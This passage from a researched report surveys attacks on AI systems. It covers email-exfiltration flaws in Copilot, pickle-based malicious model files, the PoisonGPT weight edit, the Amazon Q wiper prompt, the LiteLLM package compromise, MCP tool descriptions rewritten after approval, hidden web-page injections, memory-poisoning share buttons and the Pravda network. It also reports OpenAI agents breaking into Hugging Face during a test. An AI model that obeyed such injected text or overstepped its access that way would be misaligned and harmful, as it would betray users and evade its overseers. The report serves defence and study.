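where the standard rounds up to one decimal place. These are exactly the two official scores for SearchLeak. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft gave it 6.5 because the victim must click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it assumed no action by the victim. Varonis called the same flaw critical, a label that the standard reserves for scores of 9.0 and above.

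EchoLeak's severity scores also differ. Microsoft scored it at 9.3, but CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a later analysis with settings that give 7.5. That analysis assumed that the damage stayed within Copilot and that the attacker could read data but not change it. The first assumption seems too mild, since Copilot searches a person's mail, files and chats.

A high severity score also doesn't mean that an attack is likely. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a score of 9.3 but an estimated 0.5% chance that anyone would exploit it in the next 30 days.

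### Whether anyone used these flaws

Microsoft reported no exploitation of EchoLeak, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because Microsoft runs the service and can examine its own records. Customers usually can't check whether they were affected. In EchoLeak, the source of the answer was hidden, and in ShadowLeak, the data never passed through the customer's network. The lack of reported victims is therefore weak evidence that there were none, though it is no reason to assume there were some.

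OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, claims that attackers stole data before OpenAI fixed the flaw. But an AI system wrote that summary, and The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent only as a flaw that researchers discovered. Without a named victim or a record of the theft, the claim is not good evidence of a live attack.

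Attackers had time to find the same flaws. Salesforce took six weeks to repair ForcedLeak after Noma's report, and OpenAI took about seven weeks to repair ShadowLeak. EchoLeak took about four months, and the last two ReLeak flaws took roughly three months. The flaws had also existed for an unknown time before anyone reported them. Ravia believes that no setting available to customers would have prevented EchoLeak. But Microsoft's repair reached every customer at once, whereas flaws in installed software often remain open for years on machines that nobody updates.

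## Case reports of tampered models, packages and tool connectors

The pump manufacturer might run its assistant on its own computers instead of renting one. It would then download an open-weight model, install software packages that link it to the mailbox, and add connectors that give it tools. Someone who alters any of these can attack the company without poisoning training data or sending the company an email.

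The company might also download add-on weights, usually called an adapter, that prepare the model for accounting work. The most common kind stores two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, for each weight matrix $W$ that it changes. The application adds their product to the original:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter's inner dimension is 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$ numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$. Even a small adapter can be unsafe, since a very small set of added weights was enough to cause the emergent misalignment described earlier.

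### Model files that run code

A model file needs to contain only numbers and their arrangement, but some formats can also contain instructions for the computer. Developers who use PyTorch, a library for neural networks, have often saved models with pickle, Python's general tool for storing objects. A pickle file is a series of steps for rebuilding an object, and one permitted step is to call a named function with given inputs. An attacker can name a function that starts another program, which the computer then runs while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

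Loading a safetensors file does not execute any code from it. The file starts with a list of each matrix's name, number type, dimensions and position, and the rest is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. PyTorch has also reduced the risk from pickle files. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, it has by default blocked them from calling functions that are not on an approved list.

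Hugging Face runs the largest public website for sharing open models and scans uploaded files. In April 2025, it and the security company Protect AI reported scanning 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. They had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or roughly 3.7% of the repositories. Scanners also flag functions that a developer may have included for an innocent reason, so these figures are not a count of attacks.

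Storing weights in a safe format does not protect a user who runs other files from the same repository. AI Shield Daily (2026), a blog, relays a warning from the security company HiddenLayer about a Hugging Face repository that posed as OpenAI's. The operators of the fake repository insisted that users run a loading script directly, which bypassed the standard loading method and the site's default protections.

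Datasets can carry code too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that exploited two ways of making the site's processing software run code. The intruders could have done far more harm by altering a popular model, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked its own software packages and found them clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later report in which Hugging Face says that the agents accessed five datasets and no other customer content, and that no other public models, datasets or packages were affected. Both reports come from the company that was attacked, though it reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions before issuing the second.

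### A model edited to give one false answer

An attacker can also edit the weights themselves, which works in any file format. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security did this to GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. *PoisonGPT* describes how they made the model answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon.

They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method for changing single facts. It treats one of the model's weight matrices as a store of facts. A vector $k$ that represents a subject goes in, and a vector $Wk$ that carries information about the subject comes out. To change what the model has stored about the subject $k^*$, ROME first finds an output $v^*$ that leads to the new answer. It then changes the matrix to

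$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

where $C$ describes how the input vectors vary across a large sample of ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by $k^*$ gives $W'k^* = v^*$, so the model now has the new fact. For any other subject $k$, the output changes by

$$(v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{(k^*)^\top C^{-1}k}{(k^*)^\top C^{-1}k^*}$$

The fraction is close to zero if $k$ has little in common with $k^*$, so the edit leaves most other answers unchanged. The attacker needs no poisoned documents or training run.

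Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful language, and the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. ToxiGen, the only benchmark they reported, does not test knowledge of history, so this result is not surprising. A long enough history test might have caught this edit, but nobody can test a model on every fact that an attacker might change. *LLM Forensics* calls such edits fact injection attacks.

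The backdoor scanners described earlier would probably miss the edit too, because it has no trigger. Comparing the altered copy with the original model would reveal the edit immediately, so the attacker has to get people to download the copy without making that comparison.

The researchers opened a Hugging Face account named "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real account, so the trick relied on someone mistyping the name. According to the AI Incident Database, the researchers warned on the page that it did not belong to EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not disclose that the model gave false information. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers announced what they had done.

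### A malicious prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025, an attacker added a malicious prompt to an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for programmers that runs inside the editor Visual Studio Code. The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files. Two security bulletins from Amazon Web Services (AWS) explain how it got there:

1. Amazon keeps the assistant's code in a public repository on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change. An automatic build service ran the code in proposed changes.
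2. The attacker proposed a change containing code that read the build machine's memory and extracted the service's access token for the repository, as AWS (2025) confirmed.
3. The token had more permissions than the service needed. The attacker used it to add the malicious prompt directly to the repository.
4. Amazon's release process automatically included the addition in version 1.84.0.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* quotes a 404 Media interview in which the attacker claimed to have started with an account that had no access and to have inserted the prompt on 13 July. Amazon published the release containing it on 17 July. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), Amazon learned of the problem from outside researchers on 23 July and released a clean version the next day. The malicious version was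 available for about a week.

The attack seems to have done no damage. AWS said in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running, and 404 Media also reported in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* that the commands probably wouldn't have worked. The attacker told reporters that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". A working version could have done a lot of damage. SC Media reported in *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) that the assistant had been installed more than 964,000 times, though that figure covers every version since its launch.

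The case combines an ordinary break-in with prompt injection. A malware scanner looks for harmful program code and might well miss a paragraph of English. Training a model to rank instructions may not help either, because the application supplies the malicious text and can label it as privileged. Limiting what the assistant may delete would still protect the user.

Security researchers later demonstrated a related mistake in how AWS's build services determined whose changes to run. AWS (2026) checked its other open-source repositories and the logs of the affected ones, and found that no other attacker had exploited the mistake.

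### Stolen passwords through the LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets an application use models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages.

The attackers had first compromised Trivy, a scanner that checks software for security flaws and that many projects run automatically whenever their code changes. Akamai (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP had stolen an access token from Trivy's repository through a badly configured automatic process. On 19 March, the group used the token to replace the code behind 76 of 77 version labels of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. Any project that then ran the scanner also ran the group's code, which could read the project's passwords. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers probably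 gained access to LiteLLM this way. They uploaded their versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, so a developer who read its code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

The first version had malicious code hidden in LiteLLM's gateway. The second also contained a file that ran whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. If it was running on a cluster of servers, it also tried to install a backdoor on every machine.

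A bug in this code led to its discovery. The file started a second Python process, which ran the same file and started a third, and so on until the computer crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how one of the company's engineers traced the crash to LiteLLM, which had been installed because a connector running in the code editor Cursor depended on it. Without the bug, the attack might have lasted much longer.

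LiteLLM's developers say the compromised package was available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload until PyPI blocked the package. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because PyPI hosted the files. The first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act.

People and automatic systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in those 152 minutes. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, this means that a large share of users took whatever version was newest:

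$$\frac{119{,}000}{152 \times 1{,}700} \approx 46\%$$

The others had mostly fixed the version they wanted. LiteLLM's official ready-made server image did this, so companies using it were not affected.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since one company's systems may install a package many times a day. Mercor was the first company to confirm a breach, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not confirm this.

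The Mercor breach is also relevant to poisoning because the company recruits experts who produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An intruder who can change a supplier's files could plant poisoned examples in post-training data, which is otherwise hard for an outsider to reach. The reports concern stolen data and include no claim that anyone altered what Mercor delivers to its customers.

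### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. When an application starts, it requests a list of tools from each connector. The connector returns each tool's name, required inputs and plain-language description, and the application places these in the model's context.

An attacker who controls the connector can add instructions to a tool's description. The model reads the description on every task, even if it never uses that tool, and the instructions can be about another company's tool. Suppose the pump manufacturer installs a connector that looks up exchange rates. Its description could include an instruction to put every payment through an extra "verification" step, which sends the invoice to the attacker. The clerk who approved the connector may have seen only its name and a short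 summary.

Reading a tool's full description before approving it is not enough, because the connector sends the description again at each start and can change it. Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with an agent that used both their own connector and a genuine WhatsApp connector. Their connector first offered a harmless tool that returned a random fact. After the user approved the tool, the connector sent a new description with instructions for the agent to change how it sent WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's message history to the researchers' number through the genuine connector. The WhatsApp connector itself had no flaw, and the agent never had to call the malicious tool. The researchers used their own accounts, so the demonstration does not show how often criminals do the same.

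An application can defend against the change by storing a hash of each description when it is approved and asking for approval again if the hash differs. The connector can still return malicious text in its results, which is the ordinary indirect injection measured in the contests. If the connector runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier can also change what a tool does without changing its description.

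### What signatures, hashes and component lists prove

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one for which someone computed the hash. A digital signature also shows who vouches for the file. The publisher signs the file's hash $H(f)$ with a private key, and anyone can check the signature $\sigma$ with the matching public key:

$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key},\, H(f),\, \sigma) = \text{true}$$

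A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the file is harmless or that the owner is still the only one who controls the key.

PyPI also recommends a system in which the registry accepts a release directly from a project's normal build process, without a long-lived password. The release can then carry an attestation, a signed record of the process that produced it. A further precaution is to wait a few days before installing any new version, so that others have time to find problems. In the two software cases, these checks would have given different results:

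| Check | Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|
| File matches the one on the official download site | Yes | Yes |
| File came from the project's normal release process | Yes | No |
| A three-day wait would have avoided it | No, it was available for about a week | Yes, PyPI blocked it within three hours |

An attestation would not have exposed the Amazon release, because the malicious prompt was already in the repository when the normal process built the release. A missing attestation could have exposed the LiteLLM versions, but only if users had come to expect one, and LiteLLM adopted the system after the attack. Waiting also delays urgent security repairs unless the company makes an exception for them.

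Hashes also help after an attack. AWS published the hash of the tampered release so that customers could find copies of it. LiteLLM's developers compared 20 earlier versions on PyPI with the code on GitHub, found no sign of tampering and published those versions' hashes. They now sign their server images.

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every package in an application and its version, including indirect dependencies, which are packages that other packages brought in. With such a list, the pump manufacturer could have searched for the two bad versions of LiteLLM within minutes, even if nobody there remembered installing it. But the company could not have learned of the problem from a list made before 24 March, and a list without indirect dependencies would have missed the copy that crashed FutureSearch's machine.

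A hash from EleutherAI would have distinguished the genuine GPT-J-6B from the edited copy. A signature from the impostor's account would have been valid too, so the company must also check who signed the model.

None of these checks shows how a model was trained. Huynh and Hardouin point out that even if a developer publishes its data and code, others can't confirm the weights by repeating the training, because small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights and a large model costs too much to train twice. Their company was building AICert, a product to prove cryptographically that a particular dataset and program produced a model. Such a proof would rule out an edit made after training, like theirs, but it would not show that the dataset was clean. If the data contained a few hundred poisoned web pages that the developer had missed, the model could have a backdoor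 even though the certificate was accurate.

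## Attacks observed in live use

The tampering at Amazon and LiteLLM was discovered because outsiders noticed it or a computer crashed. Researchers have to search for attacks to learn how common they are. The easiest place to search is the public web, where anyone can read the pages attackers have prepared for AI systems.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variants of an order to disregard earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. After they removed tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses, 12,075 injections remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts:

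$$\frac{9{,}676}{1.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0008\% \text{ of pages}, \qquad \frac{285}{24.8 \text{ million}} \approx 0.001\% \text{ of hosts}$$

The injections appeared on about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000. Site operators wrote about 81% of them, while comments and other posts by visitors accounted for only 1.8%.

To study what the injections were for, the researchers added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Some injections had more than one aim:

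| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an AI bot reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or job applicant | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their content. Attempts at theft were very rare, but another 157 injections, counted under disruption, contained commands to do things such as delete a database.

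The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, which had to summarise each page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the page had been reduced to plain text, and 8% for small models reading plain text. It was 1.1% when the models were given the page's HTML code, which can show that the text was hidden. About a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mainly because the page was too long for the model, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would have carried out a harmful action.

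Google published a similar search in April 2026, using Common Crawl's monthly releases of 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers looked for known phrases, had a Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place in its document, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were simple and mostly seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

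Google found a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

A search for known phrases finds only the wording someone thought to include. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their search may miss disguised text, languages other than English, and instructions inside images. A site could also show an injection only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page. The EchoLeak email would probably have escaped such a search because it read like a routine request to an employee. Both studies also leave out private email and most social media. They therefore give a minimum for one kind of injection on one part of the internet, and the pump manufacturer can learn little from them about its own mailbox.

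### Scam pages and payment links

Security companies have described more serious cases. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, listed 22 techniques it had seen attackers use to hide or phrase injections. Some make text invisible by shrinking it to zero size or matching its color to the background. Others replace letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, split a sentence across several parts of the page, or assemble it with a script after the page loads.

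One scam page, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, combined many of these techniques. It advertised military glasses with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Repeating the message in many forms helps an attacker because a filter has to miss only one. In a heading, Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but it also states in the article that it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker.

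The other cases include pages that try to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 grades severity by the author's apparent aim, not by the outcome. Data destruction, which it grades as critical, made up 14.2% of the aims in its data, but this category includes a single hidden line asking an AI system to delete its database.

Forcepoint, another security company, published ten cases in April 2026. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes hidden instructions to reveal a secret key or visit a site's administration page, and hidden text that imitates one of Anthropic's internal control codes to make a model refuse to answer. The secret-key page also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking competition, so it may be a puzzle. In another case, a blogger wanted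 AI summaries to credit him by name and mention cows. The $5,000 PayPal page is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice.

Sewani sees the reuse of wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their injections, but they saw no evidence of coordination. People could have copied a popular joke. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

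Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell products that block such pages, and Google has an interest in showing that its AI products are safe. The pages are real, but a vendor chooses which ones to describe and how alarming to make them sound. Most of Khodayari's team work at a university or a public research centre, and theirs is the only one of these studies with enough figures to calculate how rare the injections are.

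Researchers can also observe attackers by setting up a decoy, or honeypot. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes decoy servers that appeared to offer a language model to anyone who connected. Visitors tried to make the model reveal passwords, system instructions, earlier conversations and files. They also attacked the server software directly to obtain cloud access keys. Unlike many of the web pages, these attacks targeted what looked like a working system. But they are direct injections, and a company can prevent most of them by not exposing its model server to the internet. The passwords on the decoys did not work, so the experiment could not show what the visitors would have done with real ones.

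### Companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memory

The clearest evidence of ordinary businesses using injection comes from Microsoft (2026). Many websites now have a button for summarising the page with AI, which links to an assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT. The link's address contains a prompt, as in the Reprompt attack. On some sites, the prompt includes both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations, when the user may have forgotten clicking the button.

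Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 legitimate businesses. The businesses were in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising. A free software package and website plugins generate such buttons, so a marketing department can add one without technical skill.

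Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' memories but did not count how many succeeded. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. However, it looked only at links in emails, so it would have missed any button whose link was never emailed. Microsoft has a commercial interest, because its post supplies search commands for security software it sells, but the companies' prompts are easy to read and their purpose is obvious.

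The likely harm to the pump manufacturer is a biased choice of supplier. A buyer might click the button on a steel company's website in March, then in June ask the assistant to compare steel companies. The buyer can check the assistant's saved memories and delete anything unfamiliar. The manufacturer can search its email for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted".

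### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison training data involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that publishes pro-Russian articles in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, its researchers found the sites so awkward for people to use that they suspected the sites were meant for software. They named the practice LLM grooming.

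There is some evidence that Russian propagandists aim to get their text into AI training data. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, UK and EU sanctions. The plans include imitations of Wikipedia and reference sites built to enter AI training datasets. They do not show that the text reached a model or changed its answers.

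NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat the network's false claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots did so 33% of the time. According to PSM's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*, the audit used 15 of these claims. Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* reports that the chatbots gave no response in another 18% of cases.

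*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputes this interpretation. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times in each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support the claim.

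The links appeared only in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and never in answers to questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers therefore blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds the Pravda article because there is little else to find. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

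The 5% rate depends on the choice of questions as much as NewsGuard's 33% does, and 13 questions are a small sample no matter how often the researchers repeat them. The two explanations can also both be true. A propagandist who invents a detailed story about a laboratory creates a subject that no reliable source has covered and supplies the only article about it. The researchers acknowledge that someone may create a data void on purpose.

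### Whether the claims came from training or from live search

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training or because it has just found the claim on the web. Let $s$ be the share of answers for which live search returns a page containing the claim. If $a$ is the chance that the chatbot repeats the claim after reading such a page, and $b$ is the chance that it repeats the claim without one, then

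$$P(\text{repeats}) = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

An audit that counts repetitions measures only the total. If search returns such a page two-thirds of the time and the chatbot repeats the page's claim in half of those cases, the total is 33% even if $b$ is zero and the training data had no effect. The total would also be 33% if search never returned such a page and $b$ were 0.33.

Researchers could measure $b$ by asking the same questions with search switched off. But a high value of $b$ would not prove that the Pravda network had poisoned the model, because the model might have learned the claim from Russian state media, made it up, or agreed with a leading question. A better test would take a claim that appeared only on the network's sites and compare models trained before and after it appeared. Neither NewsGuard's summary nor the reply reports such a test, and NewsGuard describes the network as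 infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

Later studies point mostly to search as the cause. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers collected from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. The percentages measure how often answers cited these sources, not how often the answers were false.

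The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. One model cited the outlet's own article as its source, which is direct evidence that it retrieved the article. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that when journalists at the German broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions, the chatbots named the Pravda network as a source only twice.

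If search is the main route, the network is poisoning retrieved documents, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments, but with the whole web as the document store. An assistant's operator can then stop it by excluding the sites from search results, without retraining the model. Centrum.cz also cites the experiment with 250 poisoned documents as evidence that this many are enough to get information into a model. That experiment planted a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, and did not test whether 250 articles can make a model state as true a political claim that other documents contradict.

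Some developers already guard against poisoning through training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a language model's developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data, a step they believe nobody had described before. Blocking these sites does not remove their claims when they are repeated elsewhere, and the NDR journalists warn that the network also uses Wikipedia.

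The American Sunlight Project estimated that EU users receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It combined survey data on chatbot use with Google search trends, an estimate of answers per visit and an estimate of the share that Russian sources influence. Errors in these four steps multiply, so if each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from about 31,000 to 8 million.

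### Efforts to spoil training data

Opponents of AI companies openly try to damage training data with tools such as Poison Fountain and Nepenthes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced a few hundred documents from such tools into Common Crawl, but did not test whether the documents made any model worse.

Many hidden instructions on web pages have a similar motive but work differently. Google's researchers found one that tries to lure AI agents to a page of endless text, which may waste an agent's time and computing power but does not change the model. An instruction takes effect when a model reads it in its context. During pretraining, the same words are only more text to predict, and the page usually does not include the response that the author wants. About 45% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends with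 a page, so a developer who extracts only the page's text would discard them.

### Whether an outsider has backdoored a major model

None of the studies or incident reports described so far documents an outsider planting a backdoor in a major commercial model through its training data. The closest cases are Huynh and Hardouin's edit of a finished model and the Mercor breach, for which reports mention only stolen data.

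This lack of cases would be reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed a successful attack. If $p$ is the chance, before considering the lack of reports, that some major model has such a backdoor, and $r$ is the chance that a backdoor would have become public by now, then

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 10%. If nine out of ten backdoors became public, the absence of reports would lower the chance to about 1%. If only one in twenty did, the chance would still be about 9.5%.

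The value of $r$ is probably low, because ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor and customers of a closed model cannot look inside it. An attacker who wants to use the backdoor later has reason to keep it secret, and a developer who found one might fix it without announcing it. Researchers are much more likely to find attacks on applications, because the malicious text often remains on a page or in an email that they can read.

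The absence of known cases does not mean that backdoors are common but undetected, since an attacker would still have to get enough poisoned data past a commercial developer's filters, and its effects would have to survive post-training.

### Surveys and incident databases

A company survey counts respondents who say their organisation had an AI security incident. Some will not know about an attack. EchoLeak, for example, was designed to leave no visible sign. Others may count a case in which an employee pasted confidential text into a chatbot, which involves no attacker. The result also depends on who chose to answer and how the question was worded.

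An incident database counts events that somebody reported, usually in the press, so it is useful for finding cases but not for measuring how often they occur. The AI Incident Database, for example, has an entry on Huynh and Hardouin's edited model, which was a demonstration. Entries can also contain mistakes. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as more than 50, but Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies.

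An attack rate also requires a count of the opportunities for attack:

$$\text{attack rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{occasions on which an application read outside text}}$$

Surveys and incident databases record only some successful attacks, and they do not measure how much outside text applications read. If a database listed 20 successful attacks one year and 40 the next, but applications read three times as much outside text in the second year, the recorded rate of attacks per amount of text read would have fallen by a third. The number of entries could also double because more journalists had started to write about the subject.
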